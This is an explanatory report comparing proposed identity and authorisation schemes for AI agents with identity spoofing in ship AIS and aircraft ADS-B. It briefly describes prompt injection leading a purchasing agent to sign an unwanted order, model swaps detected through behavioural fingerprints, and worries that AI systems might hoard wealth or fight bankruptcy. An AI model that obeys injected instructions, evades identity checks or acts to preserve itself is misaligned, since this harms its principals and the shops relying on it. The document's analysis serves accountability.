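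The covered parts must include at least the website's name, the location of the keys, and the signature's start and expiry times. Meunier and Major made it optional to cover the order itself, because most automated traffic only reads pages and covering the content would slow it down. But someone who captured a minimal signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. A careful wholesaler would insist that the signature cover the order's content, and would ask the agent to include a one-time number so that nobody could submit the same order twice.

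The signature also identifies the deployer rather than the instance. A signature on the false tip in Philadelphia would have identified Anthropic but not the test run. The protocol lets an agent sign extra information, so a deployer could add a reference number for the instance. Chan and colleagues' third condition is that the ID belongs to the instance that presented it. Without a reference number, that condition holds only for the company as a whole.

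The wholesaler then checks the token and finds that the account service's signature is valid, the token names this agent, the permission has not expired, and the $360 order is within the limit.

The wholesaler checks the registration more thoroughly when the risk is higher. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. At the bronze level, which is probably enough for a $360 coffee order, the wholesaler checks the agent's certificates. At the silver level, it also compares them with the domain's records, and at the gold level it confirms that the registration is in the transparency log.

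Even if every check succeeds, the café owner may never have wanted the order. A web page that the agent read while comparing prices might have contained hidden instructions to buy something else, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent would then sign that order with its genuine key. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could inspect the agent's history for such instructions and add a certificate to its ID, but that party would see the whole conversation.

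Delegation to further agents makes the wholesaler's job harder. Suppose the assistant passes the order to a specialised purchasing agent. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, so both agents can sign. Meunier and Major point out that the second signature shows only that the first was present, not that the first agent agreed to the hand-over. NIST describes work on "transaction tokens" that would carry the user's authority from one agent to the next and narrow it at each step. This would help fill the gap that Otsuka and colleagues found in longer chains of delegation.

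### Withdrawing a permission, a key or a registration

The café owner might cancel the permission at the account service on Wednesday. If the wholesaler asks the service about each token, it will find out immediately, but if it checks only the signature and expiry date, it will accept orders until Friday. Short-lived tokens limit the damage in either case.

If someone steals the agent's signing key, the deployer has to remove the public half from the address where it publishes its keys. Web Bot Auth has no other form of revocation and no way to alert the shops. In Meunier and Major's sample, shops may keep a saved copy of the keys for 24 hours, so the thief could go on placing orders for up to a day.

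The registry can also revoke a registration. Under the ANS draft, it checks the domain again whenever the deployer renews the registration or changes the version. If it detects that control of the domain has changed, it must revoke the old registration, and it records the revocation in the transparency log. A separate monitor compares the agent's live records with the log and publishes any discrepancy, but it cannot revoke registrations. A wholesaler that checks only Web Bot Auth signatures won't notice a revocation or a discrepancy, because it never consults the register.

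None of these steps cancels an order the wholesaler has already accepted. If the café owner disputes the bill in March, the wholesaler will need the signed order and the token, and the deployer will need its logs. Chan and colleagues do not specify how long an ID should remain accessible after an instance stops, but they compare the question to rules that require banks to keep records for fixed periods.

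### Other places to put the trust

ANS, Web Bot Auth and DNSid all rely on control of a web address. DNSid was designed by Identity Digital, a domain registry company, which has submitted it to the IETF, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). Domain names are cheap, and every website can already look them up. But the holder of a domain can sell it or let it lapse, and someone else can then take it over. In this respect a domain name is more like an MMSI than an IMO number.

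*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) rejects domain names for this reason and proposes permanent identifiers that are never reassigned. It is another individual draft without IETF endorsement. Each of its strongest identities depends on a piece of hardware, such as a computer's security chip, that contains a secret key and has been certified as genuine by its manufacturer. Each chip can support at most one identity. This limit is meant to ensure that anyone attempting a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, would need a separate chip for every false identity.

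Drake needs a single worldwide registry to enforce the limit, because a second registry could accept the same chip again. Competing companies would enrol agents and pass the entries to this registry. An agent on a rented cloud server would often have only a simulated chip, which the server company can create at will. The draft therefore puts such agents in a lower tier and doesn't claim that their identities are scarce.

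The design is better at recognising an agent than at finding the person behind it. It does not require a human operator, and the core record contains the identifier, its status, the company that enrolled the agent and the agent's hardware history. A wholesaler could use the register to recognise an agent that had cheated it last year, but might not learn whom to sue. Nobody has the authority to revoke an identity, although a shop can refuse to deal with the agent.

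*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft that also lacks IETF endorsement, centres on who is responsible for an agent. Each agent has a founding document, and the hash of that document is the agent's identifier. The document names an owner, whose own record must give the legal identity of a person or organisation. An agent that gets a new owner needs a new founding document, so its identifier changes too.

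The agent also keeps a signed record of every action, including what authorised it, and each record contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. The chain resembles the continuous synopsis record that a ship keeps for life, but with hashes that expose tampering. They cannot reveal an entry that was false when the agent wrote it. The owner's name is only as reliable as the platform that issued the founding document.

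The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart, already identifies organisations worldwide. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and accredits the organisations that issue the codes. The LEI also has a digitally signed version, and *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that applies it to payments by agents. The ANS draft has an optional field for an LEI. When a platform registers an agent for a customer, the entry can identify the platform in one field and give the customer's LEI in another, so an investigator can find both. This works for the wholesaler and the deployer but not for somebody buying a birthday present, because consumers don't have LEIs.

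ERC-8004, a proposed standard, registers AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers, rather than in a central registry. Each agent gets a unique token that points to a description of it, and separate registers hold feedback from others and the results of checks on its work. Anyone can see which account holds the token and when it changed hands. But an account is just a cryptographic key, and nobody has to verify who controls it. The holder can also transfer the token, along with the agent's good reputation, to someone else.

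| Design | What it identifies | Whom a shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A version of an agent at a domain name | The registry that checked the domain, and the log's operator |
| Web Bot Auth | A web address that publishes keys | Whoever controls the address |
| Authenticated delegation | A user, an agent and the permission that links them | The service that identifies the user |
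| Drake's registry | One lasting agent, tied to a chip at the top tiers | The chip's manufacturer, the enrolling company and the single registry |
| Hood's identifier chain | An agent, its owner and each of its actions | The platform that issued the founding document |
| LEI | A legal entity | The issuer that checked the entity, under GLEIF's supervision |
| ERC-8004 | An entry on a blockchain | The blockchain for the entry's history, and the holder for everything else |

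These designs are mostly compatible. A deployer could sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, register its agents with ANS and include an LEI in the entry. The café owner would still depend on the account service for the permission, and the wholesaler would have to trust four or five organisations to accept an order for 20 kilograms of coffee.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

Web Bot Auth has advanced further at the IETF than the other designs in the table. It started as Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing at the IETF. On September 1, 2026, it became the official document of a working group, according to the history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group intends to make it a standard but can still change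 any part of it.

Another IETF working group, WIMSE, deals with programs that need to identify themselves to one another. Sheffer (2026) submitted a new version of the group's draft on signed requests in April. NIST expects the group's work to help companies manage their own agents. NIST considers consumers' agents a harder case, because a shop has little control over how they identify themselves and may not be able to tell them from people.

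The individual drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Drake's latest version dates from October 27, 2026, while Hood's was due to expire on December 3. The ANS draft was due to expire on October 15, but work on ANS has continued elsewhere. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced in June that it intended to host ANS, and the project launched there on November 10. According to the Linux Foundation, 11 organisations support ANS, and its specification now consists of seven documents. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes all the published specifications as drafts. The Linux Foundation (2026) also announced a separate project in May, DNS-AID, which is meant to help agents find each other.

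NIST is at an earlier stage and has not yet finished a guide to identifying agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February for comments on a possible project. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27. But *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still invites comments on whether a demonstration or something else would be most useful. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

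## What counts as one agent

Web Bot Auth identifies a web address, the Agent Name Service identifies a version of an agent, and the ID that Chan and colleagues propose identifies roughly one conversation. An investigator counting the agents that visited a shop one afternoon could get three very different totals, depending on which scheme they used.

Rebuilt ships pose a milder version of this problem. If a yard cut a ship in two and built a new half onto each piece, the IMO number would stay with the old engine room, and the other ship would need a new number. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to apply and always assigns the old number to just one ship.

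An aircraft keeps its manufacturer's serial number even when mechanics replace its engines, wheels and instruments. Chan and colleagues point out that its registration mark can lead to maintenance records for individual systems on board. Investigators can then look up both the aircraft and the part that failed.

Unlike a ship, which can carry a permanent identification mark in its engine room, an AI agent has no physical part to mark. Its model, software, interaction history and keys are all data that somebody can copy or replace, so a rule that identifies an agent by one of them may match a thousand agents instead of one.

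### Five candidates

If the number identified the model, an investigator could ask its developer about known faults and warn other users. But everyone who uses the model would share the number, and if the model is free to download, the developer may not know who is running it.

A number for the deployed system, meaning the model and the software around it, would identify the deployer, which can fix a fault for all its users or shut the system down. It would reveal little about any one user's agent, because two agents on the same system can behave very differently if, for example, one is following a swindler's instructions.

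If each instance had its own number, the deployer could use it to find the transcript and stop that agent without disturbing the others. But an instance may last only a few seconds, and its number is useless if the deployer has deleted the logs or the user ran the agent without a deployer.

If the key served as the identifier, an investigator could group everything signed with it. But that group may not correspond to one agent, because a thousand instances can share a key, one instance can use several keys, and a thief can copy a key.

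A registration number for the principal identifies somebody who can pay compensation. On its own, it doesn't identify which of the principal's agents caused the damage, so the only safe response might be to stop them all.

### Where an instance begins and ends

Chan and colleagues chose the instance. They define it as an abstraction that corresponds to an initial user and a context window, the text available to the model when it responds. They chose it because instances do not affect one another unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. An agent's malfunction an hour ago matters to a shop dealing with the same instance now, but much less to a shop dealing with another instance of the same system.

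The identifier has two halves, one for the system and one for the instance. The proposal includes tentative rules for four awkward situations:

| What happens | What the deployer does with the ID |
|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved conversation | Keeps the old ID, because earlier incidents may still affect the agent's behaviour |
| A user asks for a different response and continues from both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, with a link to the original |
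| Software combines several instances into a composite | Creates a new ID linked to the old ones, because the original instances can keep running |
| A user fine-tunes the system, training it further on new examples | Changes the system half and links it to the original system |

A user can get around these rules without much skill. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user could paste an old conversation into a new one, leaving no link between the two. A user could also combine two instances with software on a home computer, where neither deployer would notice. A deployer could search for similar conversations from the same user, but Chan and colleagues consider such invasive measures suitable only when the stakes are high.

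The simple definition also leaves out memory that an assistant carries from one conversation to the next. A fuller definition in the appendix uses the whole history of interaction, so an assistant with such memory would presumably remain one instance for as long as the memory lasted.

### Fingerprints of a model and its behaviour

A deployer could build a good reputation with one model, then secretly replace it with a cheaper or malicious one and keep signing with the same key. To expose such swaps, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a key, and a signed record of the owner and the permissions the owner has given.

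The model's fingerprint includes a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Outsiders can't check this hash while the agent is running, because the operator keeps the weights secret. They have to infer a change from behaviour, such as how quickly the agent responds and how often it refuses a request. The system raises an alarm if, for at least one of these measures,

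|observed value − normal value| > tolerance

In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The owner receives an alert when the response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A rise to 280 milliseconds would trigger an alert, but a rise to 230 would not.

Ramil and colleagues prove that this test detects a replacement model, assuming the replacement changes some monitored measure by more than the tolerance. They acknowledge this assumption and add that slow networks could cause false alarms. The trading agent is hypothetical and the paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how often real replacements would exceed the tolerance.

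It also doesn't show that fingerprints survive an update. The hash doesn't, since any change to the weights produces a new one. The deployer can register the new hash, but then it is the key and the owner's record that link the new version to the old one. The behavioural fingerprint might survive, but a tolerance wide enough to pass a legitimate update will also pass a fraudulent replacement that changes the same measures by the same amount.

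Behaviour may also stay the same when an agent's identity changes. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied agents whose system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, assigned them a persona with a name and character. When the prompt stopped stating the persona, agents could revert to the model's default identity with no visible change in behaviour. The study covered only one family of models and one way of deploying them.

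Fingerprints cannot distinguish copies. Ramil and colleagues accept that agents from the same release share a hash, and they use keys to tell them apart.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

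The article distinguishes thin identity from thick identity, which answer different questions that the FBI might ask. Thin identity links each act to a human who may be held responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that legal penalties can target the unit whose behaviour they are meant to change.

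Most proposals for agent identifiers aim at thin identity, which links an agent to its principal. Arbel and colleagues think this is not enough, because a principal may be bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful one cannot supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare the principal to a shop whose employee commits a murder. Suing the shop may be appropriate, they argue, but the law also needs to deter the employee.

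They illustrate the difficulty of thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if both are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Whether to count one agent or two therefore depends on the twins' goals. Researchers can't yet read an AI system's goals reliably from its weights, and similar behaviour can serve different goals.

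### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this measurement problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Its human owners are listed in a public register, but AI systems run it. The company can own property, make contracts and be sued.

One AI system receives the company's secret key and can issue limited tokens to other AI systems, such as a token that allows purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI system does with these credentials counts in law as the company's act. A bank or shop can check the credentials against public keys in the register without working out how many AI systems are involved.

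This would provide thin identity if the register verified the owners. Thick identity is supposed to follow from competition. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the company would hold both. The system in charge would therefore have reason to give wide powers only to systems that share its goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear, and the survivors would tend to act as coherent agents.

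That is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and the evidence for it is mostly an analogy with human firms. Competition also takes time, while many agents finish their work within minutes.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system doesn't need to feel fear or pain, as people do, for penalties to work on it. It only needs to change its behaviour when the costs change. This is reasonable for a system that is still running when the penalty arrives, because today's agents do adapt to obstacles and costs.

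Another worry is that an AI system might behave well until it had accumulated enough wealth to be dangerous. The article argues that wealth inside a registered company is visible and can be seized, and that a lawful way to acquire resources makes crime less attractive. However, a court can seize only the wealth that remains in the company. Other critics fear that such companies would come to dominate the economy. The article replies that someone will receive the profits from AI in any case, and that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money.

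For a register, the most serious problem is an owner who abandons one company and starts another. The article promises to address both criminals who switch identities and a single catastrophic act, but its section on objections addresses neither. A footnote says that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage owners from creating many, but that depends on how high the cost is. The article favours limited liability, so an owner who put $1,000 into a company that did $1 million of damage might lose only the $1,000. Courts can sometimes make the owner of an underfunded company pay the rest, if they can find the owner.

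Argentina may go further. *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in June, with human shareholders optional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. Salib and Goldstein's answer, according to Pearson, is to consider giving the AI a bank account so that it has something to lose. But if the company had no human owner, an investigator's search could end there, and thin identity would be lost.

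### Three hard cases

The table shows how many agents each candidate would count in three situations.

| The number identifies | An agent copied 1,000 times for an hour | An agent whose model changes overnight | An agent that hires sub-agents from another deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One, shared with all the model's other users | A new agent in the morning | One for each model involved |
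| The deployed system | One, shared with all the deployer's other users | A new agent in the morning | Two systems with no link |
| The instance | 1,000, with links if the deployer records them | Disputed | Separate agents, with links if both deployers cooperate |
| The key | Anything from one to 1,000 | The same agent | One or several, depending on whose credentials they use |
| The principal | One | The same principal | One, if the second deployer knows who it is |

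Suppose that a concert venue allows four tickets per customer and a fan runs 1,000 copies of an agent for an hour. The fan can buy 4,000 tickets if the venue counts instances (the copies), but only four if it counts principals (the people the copies act for). If one copy then pays with somebody else's card, the venue needs that copy's instance number to find out why. A register therefore has to support both instance and principal numbers, and the deployer has to keep its logs for much longer than an hour.

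A model change is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues would keep the ID when a conversation is reloaded, but change the system half of the ID when the underlying model changes. If a conversation is reloaded on a different model, the natural way to combine these rules is to change the system half and keep the other half.

Philosophers disagree about whether the same individual continues when a new model takes over a conversation from an old one. Under David Chalmers's "thread" view, it can. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues instead that each model's part of the conversation is a separate individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites six coherent ways to define an AI "self", including the weights, the instance and the character.

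A register can combine them by keeping one entry and adding the date of each model change, as an aircraft's records do when mechanics replace an engine. A shop could then see that most of an agent's good record came from a model that was replaced the night before.

In the third case, suppose the café owner's assistant hires three agents from another company to compare freight prices, and one of them books a lorry that nobody wanted. Under Arbel and colleagues' rule, whether the booking counts as the café's depends on whose credentials the agent used. If it used a token from the café's A-corp, the booking belongs to the café's company, even though another deployer ran the model. If it used its own company's credentials, the haulier has dealt with a separate agent. A token that allowed only price enquiries would have blocked the booking. The rule is useful even if the prediction about coherent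 goals is wrong.

Credentials establish who is bound by the booking, but the haulier may also want to know what went wrong. That would require the second deployer to receive the assistant's ID and store it with its own logs. Otherwise, its records might show only that a customer, the first deployer, asked for freight prices.

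## False signals from ships, aircraft and agents

An identity signal is authentic if it comes from the ship, aircraft or agent that it names and nobody has altered it on the way. An AIS message about a tanker can be false in three ways. The tanker may send another ship's number, or it may send its own number with false coordinates. Or there may be no tanker, only a transmitter or a computer that produces messages about one.

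Strictly speaking, the message with the false position is still authentic, because it comes from the ship it names. Digital signatures would therefore not end spoofing. A ship that borrows another's number cannot sign as that ship without the other ship's secret key, but it can still correctly sign a false report of its own position under its own number.

### What AIS accepts

Balduzzi, Wilhoit and Pasta showed in *A Security Evaluation of AIS* (2014) that AIS accepts all three kinds of false message. They tested two routes for false messages, the radio channel and the websites that collect AIS reports from many contributors and show them on a map. For the radio tests, they connected their transmitter to the receivers by cable so that they didn't broadcast any false messages. A separate range test, 200 kilometres from the sea, used a harmless message.

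Both routes accepted a ship that did not exist, with a name, number, position and course, as well as false buoys and altered details of real ships. By radio, an attacker could also trigger a collision alarm, which might send a real ship off course and onto rocks. The attacker could also imitate the distress beacon of somebody who has fallen overboard. Ships must legally respond to such beacons, so pirates could use one as bait.

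In September 2013 the researchers reported their findings to IMO, ITU, the international association of lighthouse authorities and three tracking websites. ITU replied that it would consider improving the security of AIS. Its 2026 standard still has no provision for authentication.

### Warships that were not there

In February 2021, public AIS data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that uses AIS to monitor fishing, examined the full messages behind these tracks and found a pattern absent from the ships' real broadcasts. It then searched its worldwide database for the same pattern.

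The search flagged suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021. For 15 of them, from seven countries, Global Fishing Watch found satellite images taken at the time and place of a suspect track, and none showed the ship. When the analysts checked the same ships' normal tracks, the images showed a ship every time, so the satellites are unlikely to have missed ships on the suspect tracks.

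One false track put the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland. Others showed NATO ships entering Russian waters. On June 18 and 19, 2021, the destroyer HMS Defender appeared to sail from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it at the dock in Odessa. Four days later it actually passed through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. A false track showing the destroyer closer to shore could have been used to justify a more severe response.

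The source of the warship tracks is unknown. Receivers on land reported them but satellites never did, and a station in Poland supposedly picked up a ship more than 300 miles away, far beyond normal range. Global Fishing Watch suspects the tracks came from a simulator like the one used earlier to create imaginary racing yachts. The race organisers had fed the yachts' positions directly into a public AIS website. If the warship tracks arrived the same way, signing radio messages would not have helped unless the websites also checked the signatures.

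### Deliberate deception and interference

A ship can also broadcast a false position without anyone on board intending it. Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the sea, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with counterfeit ones. Every receiver in the area then calculates a wrong position, and AIS broadcasts it under the ship's true name. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after such an incident and was stuck for more than five weeks.

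In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell these victims from ships that falsify their own positions. They used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its course and speed. It flagged a report that was more than five kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only if the software flagged at least 70% of the reports in half an hour.

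The software then looked for places where many ships' reported positions went wrong together, because interference affects every ship in range, while a captain who falsifies a position affects only one. The study found 31 such areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of satellite-navigation spoofing, including the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. The ships in a typical area came from 30 flag states, and it is hard to imagine so many unrelated owners agreeing to falsify their positions in the same way. In January 2025 the software detected the false line that the *MSC Antonia* appeared to follow four months later, at the same latitude to the fifth decimal place.

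AIS reports from the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* placed it inland near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual. Raymaker and colleagues conclude that the ship was probably falsifying its own position. People in the port could see the tanker, so any deception was probably aimed at distant regulators, insurers and companies that track cargoes by satellite.

An estimated 16 to 215 sanctioned ships did this during the study. The range is wide because the lower figure counts only ships with a sustained episode, while the higher one counts any ship with at least one implausible report. Some of these ships may not have done it, because other vessels were using sanctioned ships' MMSIs.

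The method also misses careful deception, because a false voyage that begins near the ship's real position and continues at a normal speed could pass all three tests. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) describes fakes of roughly this kind. In the first half of 2025, at least 14 tankers that the United States later sanctioned broadcast false visits to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair to hide cargoes of Iranian oil. Nearly half of all voyages to the port shown on AIS in that period were probably simulated. Off Malaysia, more than 50 tankers a month were manipulating their positions. Lloyd's List Intelligence sells software that detects such behaviour, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but it also has analysts who study individual ships.

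### Ghost aircraft

At a security conference in 2012, Costin and Francillon demonstrated in *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)* that ADS-B receivers would accept invented and replayed messages. They used receivers of the type enthusiasts buy, and concluded that a moderately skilled attacker could do the same.

In *Experimental Analysis of Attacks on Next Generation Air Traffic Communication*, Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic (2013) found that such attacks were cheap and effective, although many specialists at the time thought they would need expensive equipment and precise positioning. They tested the attacks on an isolated receiver, with a second receiver to warn them if any signal leaked out. They put single ghost aircraft on the screen, then large numbers of them, and changed the apparent path of a real aircraft. The researchers advised against basing any safety-critical decision on ADS-B alone.

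Plane & Pilot's *No Ghosts In The Air…No Privacy, Either!* gives the usual reply that American air traffic control automatically checks ADS-B reports against radar, so a ghost aircraft would not reach the controller's screen. This is a good answer where there is radar, but a weaker one over the oceans. The check also requires keeping some of the expensive radars that ADS-B could otherwise replace, and it does not protect pilots who receive ADS-B directly. *CABBA* (Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, 2023) warns that false messages could also reach collision-avoidance systems in the cockpit and affect the crew's decisions.

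The lack of authentication also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a false message, because a recording of it proves very little about who sent it. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) points out that an operator can deny having sent such a message, since somebody else could have sent it.

Spoofing, mostly of satellite navigation, has since become a practical problem for airlines. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that ICAO counted 36,253 cases of interference between January 2023 and September 2024, and that a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. An aircraft that calculates the wrong position may broadcast it by ADS-B without the crew intending to deceive anyone, as happens with ships and AIS. Neither figure measures how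 often anyone has broadcast signals for an aircraft that doesn't exist.

*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that several attacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and put safety at risk. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had identified these threats but had not finished assessing the risks. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all of them in real time, so some incidents may have gone unrecognised.

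With drones, the weak point may be the device itself. DroneID, a tracking protocol developed by DJI, the largest manufacturer, sends the positions of the drone and its pilot to authorities such as the police. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) found that these messages were not encrypted, so other people could read them. It also found 16 security flaws in DJI's products, all of which DJI has fixed. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023) explains that some of the flaws let a user change the drone's serial number or override the tracking.

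A drone with an altered serial number would send a false identity from genuine equipment. If the drone also signed its messages, it might still sign the false number, unless the manufacturer had stored the number and the signing key where altered software could not access them.

### Checks that do not rely on the sender

Besides radar, air traffic services can check an aircraft's position by comparing arrival times at several ground stations. If a message leaves the aircraft at time t₀, a station at distance d₁ receives it at

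t₁ = t₀ + d₁/c

where c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond (a millionth of a second). The stations cannot trust the sender to give the right t₀, but they don't need it, because it cancels out when they subtract one arrival time from another:

t₂ − t₁ = (d₂ − d₁)/c

For example, if an aircraft reports a position 30 kilometres from the first station and 60 kilometres from the second, its message should reach the second station 100 microseconds after it reaches the first. If the message comes instead from a transmitter on the ground, 5 kilometres from the first station and 45 from the second, the difference is about 133 microseconds, so the reported position must be wrong.

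Two stations can show that a position is wrong but cannot determine the correct one, because many places would produce the same difference in signal arrival time. Calculating a position in three dimensions normally takes four stations. Their clocks must also agree very closely, since a one-microsecond error corresponds to 300 metres.

Raymaker and colleagues point out that the dense network of receivers this requires does not exist at sea. Radar can replace it near the coast. Elsewhere, investigators often have to rely on satellite images, as Global Fishing Watch did. The European radar satellite it used passes over any given place in Europe about every other day and reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres. Its images can refute a false track months later if the satellite passed at the right time, but they cannot help a captain decide whether to turn.

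Position checks do not catch a ship that reports its true position but uses another ship's number. In one 30-day sample, S&P Global's *Maritime State of Play Report* (2025) counted 40 radio identities sending the IMO numbers of ships no longer in service. One possible check is to identify the transmitter by its signal, which differs slightly from that of other transmitters because of small imperfections in the electronics. A spoofer who writes a false MMSI into a message cannot choose these imperfections.

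*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes how a shore station could record the radio fingerprints of known ships' transmitters. The station would then check whether each new signal comes from a known transmitter and whether that transmitter belongs to the claimed ship. Both checks are needed because a known ship using another known ship's number would pass the first. The method works only if the station has received the ship's signal before and identified the ship correctly at that time.

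The table shows what a signature and a position check would each reveal.

| What is false | Would a signature expose it? | Would a position check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A real ship uses another ship's number | Yes, unless it has the other ship's key | No |
| A ship deliberately misreports its own position | No | Yes |
| Interference gives an honest ship the wrong position | No | Yes |
| The ship does not exist | Yes, unless a registry has issued it a key | Yes |

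### Why signatures have been slow to arrive

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed certificates for AIS in 2014. The national authorities that already issue MMSIs would issue them. While in port, ships would load the certificates of important shore stations, and they would exchange their own when they met at sea. Researchers had also proposed signatures for ADS-B, but neither system routinely uses such measures.

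The messages are too short for digital signatures, as the 512-bit signature in the lighthouse authorities' trial showed, and certificates are longer still. Ngamboé and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for ADS-B whose certificates took up 1,520 bits, as much as 28 ordinary messages carry, on an already crowded frequency.

A shorter code, calculated with a secret key that all receivers share, would save space, but any receiver could then be used to forge messages, and thousands of cockpits have one. CABBA, which Ngamboé and colleagues designed, avoids this problem by delaying the release of the key. The aircraft calculates a short code with a key that only it holds, sends the code, and reveals the key afterwards. Receivers store the messages and check them when the key arrives. A forger can also learn the key then, but receivers no longer accept new messages that use it.

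CABBA fits the extra data into small changes in the phase of the radio wave, which existing receivers ignore. In laboratory tests, two types of commercial receiver continued to read the ordinary messages correctly. This compatibility matters because aircraft and their electronics last for decades, so old and new equipment would have to share the frequency for a long time. Ngamboé and colleagues expect that agreeing on a standard and making it compulsory would alone take at least five to ten years. Until the last old transmitter is gone, a forger can leave out the signature, because controllers cannot reject an unsigned message that may come from a real aircraft with old equipment.

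An organisation also has to vouch for the keys. A Japanese controller must be able to check that the key of an aircraft arriving from Brazil is genuine, so Japan must accept Brazilian certificates and find out promptly when Brazil revokes one. One proposal would give each aircraft a second certificate from the local control centre, which Ngamboé and colleagues consider cumbersome for international flights. They think a worldwide certificate system is impractical at the current level of coordination between ICAO and national authorities. CABBA also relies on certificates, so it deals better with the limited space for authentication data than with the difficulty of establishing which keys to trust.

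### Agents that borrow a name

The name a program sends when it visits a website is the closest counterpart to a ship's AIS message, because the sender can write anything in either. Some scrapers, which copy the contents of websites, use the name of Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine, because few sites want to block Google.

A website can catch scrapers posing as Googlebot by comparing the sender's network address with the addresses Google publishes for its crawler. This resembles a radar check, because a scraper can claim any name but has to use an address where it can receive the page. The check works less well for an agent on somebody's laptop or a rented server, whose address may be shared with many others or change by the next day.

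Chan and colleagues distinguish three threats to an ID that contains more than a name. Tampering means changing a genuine ID on its way to the recipient. ID spoofing means inventing an ID and attributing it to somebody else, such as a well-known AI company. Instance spoofing means using a genuine ID for an agent it does not belong to.

The encrypted connections that websites already use protect an ID from tampering in transit. A signature on the ID would also reveal any change, and would prevent ID spoofing as long as the recipient knows which key belongs to the company. Instance spoofing would still be possible, because a swindler can copy the ID together with its valid signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a signature that covers both the ID and the system's outputs. A swindler who copied the ID could not then produce a valid signature for a new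 order.

If all of a deployer's instances sign with the same key, as Web Bot Auth allows, one instance can still pass as another. A known ship can likewise use another known ship's number, but the shore station can listen for differences between their transmitters. Two copies of a program have no such differences, so the deployer would have to give each instance its own key and keep the other instances from reading it.

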